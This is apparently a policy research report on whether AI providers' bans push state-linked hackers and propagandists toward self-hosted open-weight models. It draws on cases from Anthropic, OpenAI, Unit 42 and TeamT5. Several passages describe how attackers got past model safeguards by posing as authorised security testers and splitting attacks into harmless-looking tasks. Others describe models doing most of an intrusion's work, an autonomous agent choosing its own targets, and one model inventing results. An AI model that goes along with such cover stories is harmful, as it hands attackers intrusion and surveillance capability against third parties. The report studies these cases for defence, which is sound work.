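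A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 broke into an AI vendor's testing environment, took the vendor's keys for several companies' models, and switched to using those models for his attacks. He then attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. His stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and he tried more than a dozen routes without success.

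People who would rather buy access than steal it can use a reseller. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, which draws on an investigation by the think tank ChinaTalk, describes a chain of businesses that collect accounts in bulk, supply false credentials and pass customers' requests to American companies. Resellers keep prices low by collecting free credits, exploiting student discounts or splitting a subscription among several customers, and some use stolen cards. ChinaTalk relied largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence, so the size of this market is uncertain.

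When sellers secretly substitute a cheaper model for the one buyers paid for, the answers can be much less accurate. Researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, tested a service sold as Gemini 2.5 on multiple-choice medical questions. It got 37 percent right, while Gemini 2.5 scored 83.82 percent through Google's own interface. One criminal group that Anthropic tracks sold access to "Claude" that connected customers to another company's model, while also stealing their Anthropic logins.

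Resellers also create a security problem for spies. A reseller can read every request, and some sell their logs, including to AI labs that use them for training. An intelligence officer who used a reseller to hide from Anthropic would reveal his targets to the reseller, which might sell that information. Running a private relay, as UNC5673 did, avoids the reseller but requires the group to obtain the accounts itself.

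### Why go to the trouble?

Operators who open dozens of accounts under false names to use a closed model could download an open-weight model for free. Their effort suggests that closed models are better for the work, or at least more convenient. If operators lost nothing by switching, the biology platform probably would not have returned within days, and OpenAI and Anthropic probably would not keep finding state-linked groups on their services.

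Cost complicates the comparison, because self-hosting requires hardware and staff, while access to closed models can be very cheap. Free trials cost nothing, resellers offer steep discounts, and the victim is billed for use of a stolen key. An operator who uses one of these may do so only because he would rather not run a model on his own computers. Hosted open-weight models weaken this explanation, since they are also cheap and he needs no hardware to use them, but they lack the secrecy of self-hosting.

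GTG-50020's case is clearer evidence that capability matters. He already had stolen keys for several companies' current models, so neither price nor hardware explains why he tried so hard to reach an unreleased one. But he was a criminal after money, and a state service might care more about secrecy. It might also use closed models for work it doesn't mind exposing and keep its most sensitive work on its own machines.

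Returning operators are also not a random sample of banned ones. Those who gain the most from closed models have the most reason to come back, while those content with an open-weight model may have switched to one without the provider knowing. Closed models were worth the trouble to the operators who returned, but they may not be to everyone who lost an account.

### What the companies do not see

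Nimmo, OpenAI's lead investigator of such cases, told reporters in October 2025 that investigators get "just a glimpse" of operators' activity because operators use several models, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks*. A company may see an operator mention another model, as in the DeepSeek case, but it can't see how the operator uses that model.

Suppose a company bans 100 operators and later recognises 20 of them on its service. If it catches every operator who returns, 20 came back, but if it catches only one in four, 80 did. The company would publish the same 20 cases either way. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes how many state-backed operators it has banned alongside how many it has seen return, so even the share of banned operators seen returning is unknown.

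Tips between companies can reveal a banned operator's move from one closed model to another, such as from ChatGPT to Claude. In a Kenyan case, OpenAI noticed that someone had returned to its service after a ban and tipped off Anthropic, which found the same kind of political posts being written with Claude. Anthropic found no evidence of government involvement in that campaign. Companies can't send such tips about a model that an operator runs on its own computers.

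The companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic picked its September 2026 cases because they were notable or new, and an ordinary second account is usually neither. A company that wants to show that its bans work has little reason to publicise every operator who comes back, although Anthropic did disclose the biology platform's return. OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with the developers of open-weight models, so when they learn that an operator has moved to one of those models, they have a motive to report it.

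Providers occasionally learn that an operator is self-hosting a model, usually because the operator asks a closed model for help with the software around it. A consultant used Claude to design a phone surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished platform ran on local models, so Anthropic's ban stopped his design work but not the surveillance. A researcher linked to Chinese military institutions ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude while building software for planning attacks on air defences. In February 2026, Nimmo and colleagues described an influence operator, linked to the Chinese police, who also used more than one model.

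The consultant and the researcher already had local models while they could still use Claude, so the bans did not cause the self-hosting. Anthropic probably would not have known about either model if the whole project had run on local hardware. Outsiders can provide some of the information that Anthropic lacks. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) cites findings by the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 that state-affiliated Chinese groups had delegated reconnaissance and malware development to DeepSeek and other open models. These findings do not show that any of the groups had lost an account first.

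### Ban at once or keep watching

Banning an operator's accounts interrupts the operation but can also stop the company from observing it. Anthropic faced this trade-off in mid-September 2025, when it detected a campaign by a group that it judged to be Chinese state-sponsored and named GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

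The hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They broke the attacks into small technical jobs that each looked harmless, and used a program they had built to combine the results. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people picked the targets and approved the important steps. Claude also made things up, sometimes claiming to have found passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results. The campaign went on long enough to trigger Anthropic's detection systems.

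Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, and banned accounts as it identified them instead of waiting until it had found them all. During those days it also notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. If Anthropic had banned the first account immediately, the hackers would have known they had been detected before Anthropic knew who else they were attacking.

However, operators can do harm while a company watches them, and with autonomous hacking the harm grows quickly. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude needed one to four hours to find a weakness and write and test an attack, with two to ten minutes of human review. Copying and sorting a victim's database took another two to six hours. A company that watches for one more day may be letting its own model break into another network. Propaganda with hardly any readers does less harm in a day, so a company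 has more time to study it.

Delaying a ban makes sense as long as what the company expects to learn would prevent more harm than the operator will do in the meantime. If he is likely to return through new accounts, the company may get another chance to study him. After the biology platform came back, for example, Anthropic learned more about the platform's research and its use of other models. If he is likely to self-host a model instead, the company may not get another chance, so it has more reason to finish mapping the operation before banning him. The risk of displacement is therefore a reason to time a ban carefully, but not to leave the account open indefinitely.

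A company can also block the dangerous requests and leave the account open while it investigates. Anthropic's biology filter had stopped the virus-related requests on that platform before the accounts were banned. Blocking is harder when a hacker disguises each step as routine security work, as GTG-1002 did.

The next table compares what Anthropic learned about GTG-1002 with what outsiders could have learned if the group had run an equally capable model on its own hardware.

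| Information | What Anthropic had | What outsiders would have had with self-hosting |
|---|---|---|
| The targets | A list of roughly 30 across several countries | Only the intrusions that victims or security firms noticed |
| The role of AI | Request logs showing which steps Claude carried out | Clues such as the speed of the attack or the style of its code |
| How the hackers got around safeguards | Their cover story and instructions | Nothing, unless someone obtained the group's files |
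| What they valued in the stolen data | Claude's sorting of the data by intelligence value | Signs of what had been copied, at best |
| A way to intervene | Closing accounts and warning victims | Repairing victims' networks and seizing or blocking the group's servers |

Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude. Its evidence suggests that the hackers later gave other teams access to the systems they had hacked, and those teams may have used another model or none at all.

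### Tracing an operator who runs his own model

Lee, who works on technology and geopolitics in Asia at the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that attacks using Chinese models are harder to trace and stop than attacks using Anthropic's or OpenAI's. He says this is because Chinese developers do not report misuse of their products. This problem is different from self-hosting, since a developer that runs its own model for customers has records it could share.

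American companies may still see prompts sent to a hosted Chinese model. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude. One of those customers was working with data from a Russian agency associated with the defence ministry and exposed working passwords for a government database. An operator who had left Claude for DeepSeek could have unknowingly sent prompts to Anthropic, which self-hosting would have prevented.

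An operator who hides his prompts still has to enter someone else's network, and the victim may be able to reconstruct much of the attack. In July 2026, an AI-driven attack hit Taiwanese government systems. According to Lee, the Israeli security firm Dream later established that up to eight agents had mapped 21 systems over four days, compromised at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream also found that the attackers had got past the model's safeguards by calling the attack an authorised test, but it could not identify the model.

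Code can also show that an AI model was used without showing which one. Google Threat Intelligence Group examined a criminal group's attack on a previously unknown flaw in a widely used administration tool. The code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, so Google was highly confident that the group had used an AI model. Google did not think the model was Gemini but did not name another.

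Investigators can often identify the people behind an attack without help from an AI company. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized web domains belonging to a Chinese contractor group whose customers included the Ministry of State Security and the Chinese military. The group had built its scanning system years before AI agents could do that work. GTG-20006 also left traces outside Anthropic's logs. It took over hotel Wi-Fi systems to infect guests' devices, and Microsoft publicly described that method in July 2026, two months before Anthropic published its findings.

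Evidence from victims usually arrives after the damage, whereas Anthropic could warn organisations while GTG-1002 was still active. AI can also make this evidence less reliable than a provider's records. If an operator has agents rewrite malware as soon as a security product detects it, investigators have fewer fixed traces to match. Even a thorough investigation may identify the attackers and their methods but not the model they used, which is a greater obstacle to counting how many operators have moved to open weights.

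## State programmes that self-host for their own reasons

A government that runs open-weight models on its own servers might have done so even if American companies had never banned an account. It may want to keep its prompts secret, save money, retrain a model on classified data or avoid depending on a foreign supplier. Most of the public evidence on these motives concerns China. The Chinese army advertises online for AI suppliers, and a user linked to the Chinese police gave a rare inside view by pasting his unit's reports into ChatGPT.

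### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025 that user asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and soon afterwards became prime minister. His plan had six parts. Fake accounts would spread negative comments about her, and people posing as foreign residents would email Japanese politicians to complain about her stance on immigration. Three more parts dealt with the cost of living, her alleged far-right leanings and anger at American tariffs. The last was to spread praise for conditions in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused to help, and the user stopped writing to it for a while.

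At the end of October he returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the same campaign. The report covered five of the six parts, leaving out Inner Mongolia. OpenAI searched for the campaign online and found a hashtag from the report, meaning "right-wing symbiont", on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv. One Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, but they do not seem to have come from OpenAI's models. The campaign reached almost nobody. Its most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and none of the YouTube videos OpenAI found had more than four. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

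The refusal therefore delayed the campaign by about two weeks at most. It is unknown which model, if any, replaced ChatGPT. The user had worked out all six parts of the plan before he asked for help, so his colleagues could have finished it by hand. They could also have used another company's closed model or one of their own.

Some Chinese state-backed operators may well have been running open-weight models on their own machines. One ChatGPT user regularly asked it to edit reports on what he called "cyber special operations", an effort to silence critics of the Chinese government at home and abroad. One draft claimed that 300 people in his province worked on it. According to the reports, the teams used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing and internal paperwork, mainly with open-weight models on local machines. One monthly report claimed that teams in the province had experimented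 with DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8, a model that recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this, and the teams may not have used these models routinely.

A ban cannot explain these local models, because the user still had his account when he described them. He also presented them as part of a much larger programme, and OpenAI found online activity from 2023 that closely matches operations he described. The case shows that a refusal by one model did not stop a campaign that had staff and a plan.

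The user's colleagues apparently had DeepSeek and Qwen, yet he gave both the plan and his confidential reports to ChatGPT, which an American company runs. ChatGPT may have written better, or the local models may have been on another team's computers. This was influence work, so the case is a poor guide to how a hacking unit would manage without ChatGPT.

### What the Chinese army asks suppliers for

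China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its requests for bids, and some of them specify an AI model. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests. Most had small budgets and deadlines of a few months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting. The requests range from language models to robots and virtual reality, and the study does not count them by type of AI.

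McFaul and Bresnick, two of its three authors, later described requests for specific language models in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In March 2025, a military unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber range, a closed network for practising attacks and defence, that had to work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent penetration". In August 2025, another unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate, write documents and analyse flight paths. A third request was for propaganda and "psychological attack" systems that used DeepSeek.

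These requests do not always show where the model would run, but a PLA laboratory that made one in May 2025 almost certainly planned to run its models itself. It asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research that used a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model, and it would not have needed the chips to send prompts to DeepSeek's own service. McFaul and Bresnick add that most of the army's requests for AI chips were for use on its own premises, although a few sought cloud computing.

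Other researchers found similar requests. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, Cheung and Lau (2025) report dozens of procurement documents that explicitly call for DeepSeek. A Reuters investigation carried by The Jerusalem Post found a dozen tenders that pointed to DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, looked at patents and military journals as well as purchases.

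| Study | Material | Period | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probasco and colleagues | More than 9,000 AI-related requests | January 2023 to December 2024 | No count |
| McFaul and Bresnick | Thousands of AI-related procurement documents | Three years to April 2026 | Examples with DeepSeek and Qwen, no count |
| Cheung and Lau | Several hundred tenders | Six months of 2025 | Dozens of documents naming DeepSeek |
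| Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post | Hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records | Mainly the two years to October 2025 | A dozen tenders with DeepSeek, one with Qwen |
| Haver | Articles, patents and procurement records | Mostly 2023 to June 2025 | Examples with Llama, ChatGLM, Qwen and DeepSeek, no count |

The studies draw on overlapping sources, so their figures cannot be added together. The figures are also tiny compared with the army's total purchasing, since its procurement site posts around 25,000 notices a day, according to Cheung and Lau. A tender shows only that a unit wanted something. Reuters could not establish whether suppliers had built all the products, and Haver warns that companies selling such tools have an incentive to exaggerate what the tools can do. The figures also exclude classified purchases, which probably include much of what intelligence services buy.

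Even so, the dates help separate the army's motives from the effects of account bans. In November 2023, three months before OpenAI and Microsoft announced their first bans, researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science complained that no language models were designed for intelligence on defence technology. They wanted the army to improve such models and their training data. In June 2024, researchers from the academy and two civilian universities described a model for military intelligence that they had built on Meta's open-weight Llama 13B. They published four months after the first bans, but may well have started work before them.

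Haver judges that the PLA very likely adopted DeepSeek's models rapidly in the first months of 2025, and the Jamestown Foundation found that notices naming DeepSeek became more frequent as the year went on. OpenAI had by then been publicly banning state-linked accounts for a year, but the January 2025 release of DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model that anyone could download, explains the timing better. However, none of the five studies tracks monthly requests for language models from before the first bans to after R1, so the bans may have added something to existing demand.

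### Work that could not use ChatGPT anyway

For some military projects, a closed American model was never a realistic choice. In October 2024, a research academy of the state arms maker Norinco applied for a patent on a language model for intelligence work. The model was based on ChatGLM, a family of open-weight models from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI).

In the design Haver describes, engineers would collect informants' reports, intercepted signals, satellite images, public sources and technical data on weapons. They would turn this material into nine datasets and have military specialists check the examples used to fine-tune the model. A separate store of the latest intelligence would supply current facts whenever an analyst asked a question. To do the same with ChatGPT, the academy would have to send OpenAI its secrets during training and again with each question. That gave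 it a strong reason to choose open weights, even if its staff had never lost an account.

The army also needs models that work without a connection. Military researchers cited by Cheung and Lau want to run DeepSeek on drones and unmanned boats, which may lose contact when an enemy jams their signals. A model available only through a company's servers would then stop working. The researchers also value DeepSeek because it needs less computing power and runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, which are less advanced than the best available.

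Chinese officials also want independence from foreign technology, a goal they call "algorithmic sovereignty". American restrictions have strengthened that wish, but account bans are a small part of those restrictions. The US government banned exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released. China's army seems to depend less on foreign models than on foreign chips. Reuters found that 35 patent applications from the army's National University of Defense Technology and a group of defence-linked universities mentioned the Nvidia A100, while 15 mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips.

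In June 2024, academics at China's main police university warned that careless use of ChatGPT could undermine the Communist Party's ideological leadership of intelligence work, because an American company had trained it largely on English text.

According to Cheung and Lau, some military experts found that DeepSeek's response times fluctuated and that it sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Others worried that an enemy could study or manipulate open-source code. Police forces were mostly still running trials, and they used DeepSeek mainly for basic tasks such as drafting documents.

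These programmes can weaken bans even though bans did not cause them. Once a unit has installed a server to run an open-weight model for translation or drone research, an officer who loses his ChatGPT account can switch to that model the same day, at little extra cost. The ban would then have pushed him to an open-weight model, even though his unit bought the server for another reason. How much the ban hindered him would depend on how well the local model did his particular job.

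### Chinese security offices on Claude

The Chinese government has its own reasons to discourage the use of American models through resellers. Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*, reports that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, publicly warned about such services on 8 June 2026. The ministry said some stored users' data without adequate encryption, so sensitive information could leak or be sold. It also warned that some secretly substitute one model for another, according to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*.

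The ministry addressed its warning to software developers and advised them to choose authorised platforms. It acknowledged that relay services were convenient and cheap and gave access to otherwise unavailable models. Neither Jiang nor TechRadar reports any order for state bodies to stop using American models, so the warning is evidence of official concern about secrecy but not of a move to self-hosting.

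Three months later the minister, Chen Yixin, described American models as a threat. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that Chen named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, though he did not accuse anyone of using them against China. An official who believes this has reason to keep Chinese data away from American companies, but also to want equally capable models for his own hackers.

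Meanwhile, staff in China's security services were using Claude. Between January and July 2026, Anthropic disrupted surveillance operations including one at a local state security bureau, which produced daily briefings on dissidents and human rights groups abroad. The bureau's manual for this work included a prompt that told Claude to act as an intelligence analyst for the Chinese state. The bureau also asked Claude for details of overseas events, such as the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

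Anthropic links another account to a city's cyber police. Its operators used Claude's coding tool to query a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors. A third operation compiled dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhist organisations and Taiwanese church leaders. One of its users told Claude that he was an information security officer for the Chinese state.

Anthropic does not explain why these people chose Claude over DeepSeek or Qwen, or report what they did after the bans. Their behaviour suggests that the rules for large military purchases do not always govern what an analyst uses on his own computer. An organisation can therefore have a policy of self-hosting and still have staff who lose a tool they use when Anthropic closes their accounts.

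OpenAI saw similar behaviour in the two Chinese influence operations it described in June 2026. The people behind one probably belonged to a social media team at a private company with provincial governments as clients. Those behind the other used terms typical of the Chinese police and asked ChatGPT to propose a system for monitoring public opinion. Both used American AI to produce posts criticising American technology policy. OpenAI could not determine why they had not used Chinese models. Four months earlier, it had reported that the "cyber special operations" did rely on Chinese models.

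### Built with Claude, run without it

Some state projects used a closed model to write their software but put a local model in the finished product. One is Lakana 360, the phone surveillance platform that a consultant designed for Mali's state intelligence service. It monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three Malian mobile networks, collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and identifies speakers even when they change SIM cards. An intelligence officer can enter any phone number and have a language model write a dossier on its user, with no check for a warrant.

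Anthropic does not name the local model or explain why a local one was chosen. The model almost certainly has open weights, since developers of closed models rarely give customers the weights. Secrecy is a plausible reason for the choice, because the consultant designed the platform to get around a legal requirement for court orders. If a model hosted by a foreign company had written the dossiers, that company could have kept a record of the people the service looked up.

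The Chinese military researcher who was building software for attacks on air defences combined the two kinds of model in a similar way. He used Claude to build about sixteen modules, including one that ranks targets by value and vulnerability. Partway through, he changed the default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan. He also connected the software to his self-hosted model, though Anthropic does not say what that model was for.

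In Russia, a small team of freelancers used Claude Code to develop a swarm of attack drones. A small language model on board would choose between attacking, observing and returning to base. The team claimed to have funding from the defence ministry and other state bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this.

The developers in these projects used Claude and open-weight models for different jobs, so the open-weight models did not replace Claude. A ban disrupts little once the software is finished. If the ban comes earlier, the developer needs a substitute that can program well, and a local model that is good enough to summarise phone records may not program well enough.

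### Russia, Iran and North Korea

It is much harder to tell how far other states self-host. CSET, the Jamestown Foundation and Recorded Future all worked from Chinese documents, and a Russian or Iranian agency could install the same models without advertising for a supplier. The larger number of known Chinese cases may partly reflect where researchers have looked.

A state without its own AI industry can still self-host, because DeepSeek and Qwen are as easy to download in Moscow or Tehran as in Beijing. Russia also has domestic models, including Sberbank's GigaChat and Yandex's YandexGPT. Chips are harder to get than models. China can buy AI chips from Huawei when it cannot get Nvidia's, but Russia, Iran and North Korea have no domestic manufacturer of that size. They can still use older or smuggled chips, or rent computing power. The Russian drone team, for example, rented a machine with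 graphics processors to train its models.

Known Russian use of closed models extends well beyond hacking. Four people whose work appeared in Russian state media, including Sputnik and RT, used Claude to write or adapt news. One employee of a state-owned outlet used it to write captions and voiceover scripts for live television. Secrecy matters little for text about to be broadcast, so these users had less reason to self-host than a spy would. OpenAI also banned accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. One user had asked ChatGPT to edit or translate plans for covert campaigns in Africa. The most ambitious plan had a budget of up to $600,000 a year. An organisation with that kind of money could probably afford to run a modest open-weight model, but OpenAI does not report whether Rybar had one.

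Iranian agencies sent Claude much more sensitive material. Two units that Anthropic ties to Iran's paramilitary and domestic security forces used 16 accounts to build surveillance tools. One gave Claude the source code of Arman, a system that stores people's national identity numbers, beliefs and criminal records, so that Claude could build a new interface for it. That unit also used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts. The other built a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times tool, that collected the identities of social media users.

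Anthropic's account of the two units mentions no local model. The units showed an American company the code of a state surveillance system, which suggests that they had no equally good alternative or that they cared more about finishing the work than about secrecy. Staff at three Iranian propaganda institutions also used Claude, getting around Anthropic's block on access from Iran by hiding their location and registering with foreign phone numbers.

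Emerald Sleet, a North Korean group, was one of those banned from ChatGPT in February 2024. Its known use was limited to simple research and drafting help, which today's small open-weight models can also provide, so it reveals little about what North Korea could run itself. The ban came almost a year before DeepSeek released R1, so even a full record of what the group did next would be a poor guide to how a North Korean group would respond to a ban now.

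## Evidence recovered from attackers' servers and malware

An attacker's server can hold settings, keys and session logs for every model the attacker tried, and malware can contain the address of the model it calls. This evidence can reveal the use of models that don't appear in purchasing notices or a provider's logs.

Researchers usually get this material because an attacker made a mistake, so it probably over-represents careless people and small operations. An intelligence service that keeps its model on an isolated network is unlikely to leave session logs on the open internet.

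### An exposed server in Zhuhai

In July 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described the server of a Chinese-speaking hacker who calls himself knaithe or KnYuan and works from Zhuhai in southern China. He sent instructions over the messaging app Telegram to Hermes Agent, an open-source framework that lets a language model run programs, search the web and continue a task without supervision. The user has to connect a model to the framework, and he connected DeepSeek. In response to one of his messages, the agent started a file server in his home directory instead of a separate folder, which exposed his keys, target lists and session logs to the internet.

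The logs include a session from 7 May 2026 in which the agent picked its own targets. It looked for servers running a tool for building AI applications, found 84 and tried to exploit a publicly known flaw in them. When that failed, it compared ten families of software and chose a more widespread product with about 25,000 installations in China. It sampled roughly 100 of them, checked about 40 and found three with vulnerable versions. It broke into none of the three, and a scan of more than 50 others was also unsuccessful. Unit 42 estimates that the agent did hundreds of hours of target selection in minutes.

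The hacker had more success working by hand. He stole data from three organisations through a flaw in a networking product and ran commands on 11 servers that hosted a data-analysis tool. He also attacked a Malaysian government body over several days, using settings he had refined for that attack.

Other accounts of the case have merged the attacker's manual and automated attacks. Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* describes him as switching to manual methods when his agent ran into login screens, which would make DeepSeek the first stage of a successful operation. Unit 42 treats the manual campaigns as separate, and all the break-ins it confirmed came from them. The case's best-known figure, more than 460 targets, also combines manual and automated attempts, so it is not a count of the targets attacked using DeepSeek.

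The hacker barely used Claude. They had installed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but its history contains only ten entries from three sessions: checks of the model setting, connection tests and one request to install a software package.

DeepSeek publishes its weights, but the hacker sent his requests directly to DeepSeek's own service instead of running the model himself, so DeepSeek could still have stopped him. He reached the American tools through a third-party proxy, which made him harder to trace.

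Unit 42's findings don't tie the attacker to a government. Unit 42 calls him an opportunist, and his automated attacks hit servers inside China indiscriminately, which would be unusual for a foreign intelligence service. His persistence against the Malaysian target suggests a clearer purpose, but not that he was working for someone else.

### Did OpenAI's safeguards push him to DeepSeek?

OpenAI told Unit 42 that its systems had refused requests that broke its rules. After continued attempts, and before Unit 42 shared its findings, the systems flagged and disabled an account that OpenAI believes belongs to this campaign. The server also held signs that the hacker had used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, in the folders where he developed attacks. He had limited the storage of responses on his own machine, and Unit 42 recovered no Codex conversations.

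Unit 42 infers that the providers' controls probably limited what the hacker could do with Western models, and that this probably led him to the most permissive model available. Among the recovered cases, this is the closest to an example of a hacker moving to an open-weight model because of an AI company's enforcement, but the evidence is weaker than the summary suggests.

Unit 42 does not say when the OpenAI account was closed, so he may have been running DeepSeek for months by then. He also had other reasons to choose DeepSeek. He already knew the model because he used it to filter an automated feed of newly disclosed software flaws. Unit 42 interprets his light use of several tools as a way of comparing what was available. Besides the American models, he had set up Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax, all from Chinese developers. His Claude Code history contains no request to attack anything,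 so it also does not support the inference that he was pushed to DeepSeek.

Even if OpenAI did drive him away, its refusals may have mattered more than the ban. An attacker loses little when a company closes an account he couldn't use for attacks. If OpenAI had refused the same requests but never banned anyone, he would have had nearly the same reason to use DeepSeek. Showing that bans cause displacement would require cases in which the closed model was helping the attacker until the provider cut off access. GTG-20006, the espionage group that relied on Claude, lost access this way, but nobody has recovered a server that shows what it used next.

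### State-affiliated groups that use DeepSeek

The best recovered evidence on state-backed operators comes from TeamT5, the Taiwanese firm whose findings Lee cites. Bloomberg reported the findings in August 2026, and other outlets carried the story, including NDTV under the title *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. According to TeamT5, Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI to handle routine tasks and develop advanced malware.

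TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs from hackers affiliated with the Chinese government. This evidence is firmer than what the ChatGPT user linked to the Chinese police said about local models, which OpenAI could not confirm. One group, Grimfengxi, used DeepSeek to write code that exploits software flaws. Another, Teleboyi, used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. A third, Huapi, used a Chinese model, probably DeepSeek, to attack a Taiwanese company's email system. TeamT5 could not always tell which model a group had used.

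Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, attributes the preference to DeepSeek's fairly strong performance and "very low cyber guardrails". The researchers add that it is cheap to run and easy to customise. Li says that Western models are highly sought after but that their safeguards take much more effort to get around. On this account, the hackers weigh a model's quality against the effort of getting around its refusals, and that effort decides their choice. Li does not mention lost accounts, and he is inferring the hackers' motives from outside, though he is well informed.

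NDTV does not report whether the groups ran DeepSeek on their own machines. An operator can customise a downloaded copy by retraining it, but he can also customise a hosted model through instructions and connected tools, as the Zhuhai hacker did. The low price is also consistent with either arrangement. TeamT5's evidence therefore shows that state-affiliated groups use an open-weight model, but not that they run it where no company can cut them off.

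The researchers had not recorded any incidents involving Moonshot's Kimi K3, a more powerful Chinese model, and they believe it costs too much for hackers to run. If they are right, even state-backed groups are sensitive to price, perhaps because contractors pay their own bills. A banned operator would then fall back on the best model he can afford, which may be well behind the best one on the market. Estimates of the capability gap that use the strongest open-weight model would therefore understate the capability he loses. Kimi K3 could also have been too new to appear in recovered material.

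### State-linked hackers who still use American models

TeamT5 also found a group, Slime22, that used Claude Code inside a Taiwanese technology company's network. After breaking in, the group set up a system that professional testers commonly use and had Claude move from one machine to others. The hackers got past the safeguards by posing as an engineer running a security test. Bloomberg does not specify in its story who Slime22 works for.

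CyCraft, another cybersecurity firm, found a public shared drive with thousands of Chinese-language screenshots from a hacking-tool start-up of about ten people. The start-up charges 300,000 to 500,000 yuan ($44,500 to $74,000) for its software and has sold it to at least four hacking groups. Activity linked to one of these groups overlaps with that of Mustang Panda, which the US Justice Department describes as backed by the Chinese government. During an attack on a Western think tank, the start-up's staff asked ChatGPT to help build a module for reading an employee's stolen Signal messages.

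The newest screenshots date from February 2026, two years after OpenAI and Microsoft announced their first bans. Because they come from the start-up's drive, they show use of a closed model without relying on OpenAI's own reporting. They also reveal a weakness in bans unrelated to open weights. Bans apply to accounts, and the state's hackers may be several contracts removed from the person who types the prompt. Even if OpenAI closed every account belonging to the start-up's customers, the start-up could keep using ChatGPT to write tools for them.

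### What a doubling of attacks can tell

TeamT5's figure compares a period before the groups adopted AI with a period after. Many things can change between two such periods. Suppose a firm counts 100 attacks in the first and 210 in the second. If the groups' staff had grown by a quarter and the firm had become better at detection, so that it caught 20 percent more of the attacks that took place, those two changes alone would raise the count by a factor of 1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5. The remaining factor, 2.1 ÷ 1.5 = 1.4, is the most that AI could explain. (These numbers are invented.)

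A comparison with groups that did not adopt AI would help. If their attacks had risen by half over the same months, the 1.4 would be a fair estimate of AI's contribution, provided that both sets of groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. They might not have, because a group that has just received more money and more targets is also more likely to try new tools. Attacks are also an imperfect measure of output, because a group that automates its scanning can launch twice as many attempts and steal no more than before.

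Even a perfect estimate of AI's contribution would not measure the effect of a ban, because the before-and-after count compares DeepSeek with no AI, while a ban replaces a closed model with DeepSeek. In the invented example used earlier, an operator's output is 30 without AI, 60 with an open-weight model and 100 with a closed one. Adopting the open-weight model doubles his output, but switching to it from the closed model because of a ban lowers his output by 40. If his output with the closed model were only 62, adopting the open-weight model would still double his output, but a ban would lower it by only 2. TeamT5's figure is consistent with a ban having either the large effect or the small one.

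It does count against one argument for bans, that they leave attackers without AI. If state-affiliated groups gain a good deal from a model as permissive and cheap as DeepSeek, a ban will rarely make them go back to working without AI.

### Malware that called a hosted Qwen model

In July 2025 CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, reported finding malware called LAMEHUG in phishing emails to Ukrainian officials. On a victim's computer, the program used Hugging Face to send written task descriptions to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model from Alibaba, and ran the commands the model returned. CERT-UA attributed the malware with moderate confidence to APT28, a group that Western governments identify with Russian military intelligence.

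APT28 is another name for Forest Blizzard, one of the five groups whose accounts OpenAI closed in February 2024. LAMEHUG is therefore the only recovered case in which a state-backed group with a known ban later used an open-weight model. The two events are about 17 months apart, and there is little evidence that the first led to the second. OpenAI had caught the group asking about satellite communications and radar, not building malware that queries a model. A group of its size may also have had other AI accounts throughout, or several teams that chose their tools independently.

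The malware's design is a better explanation than the ban. A program that calls a model from inside a victim's network needs one it can reach over the internet. Many developers use Hugging Face, so traffic to it attracts less suspicion than traffic to an unknown Russian server. Hugging Face also says its routing service stores no prompts.

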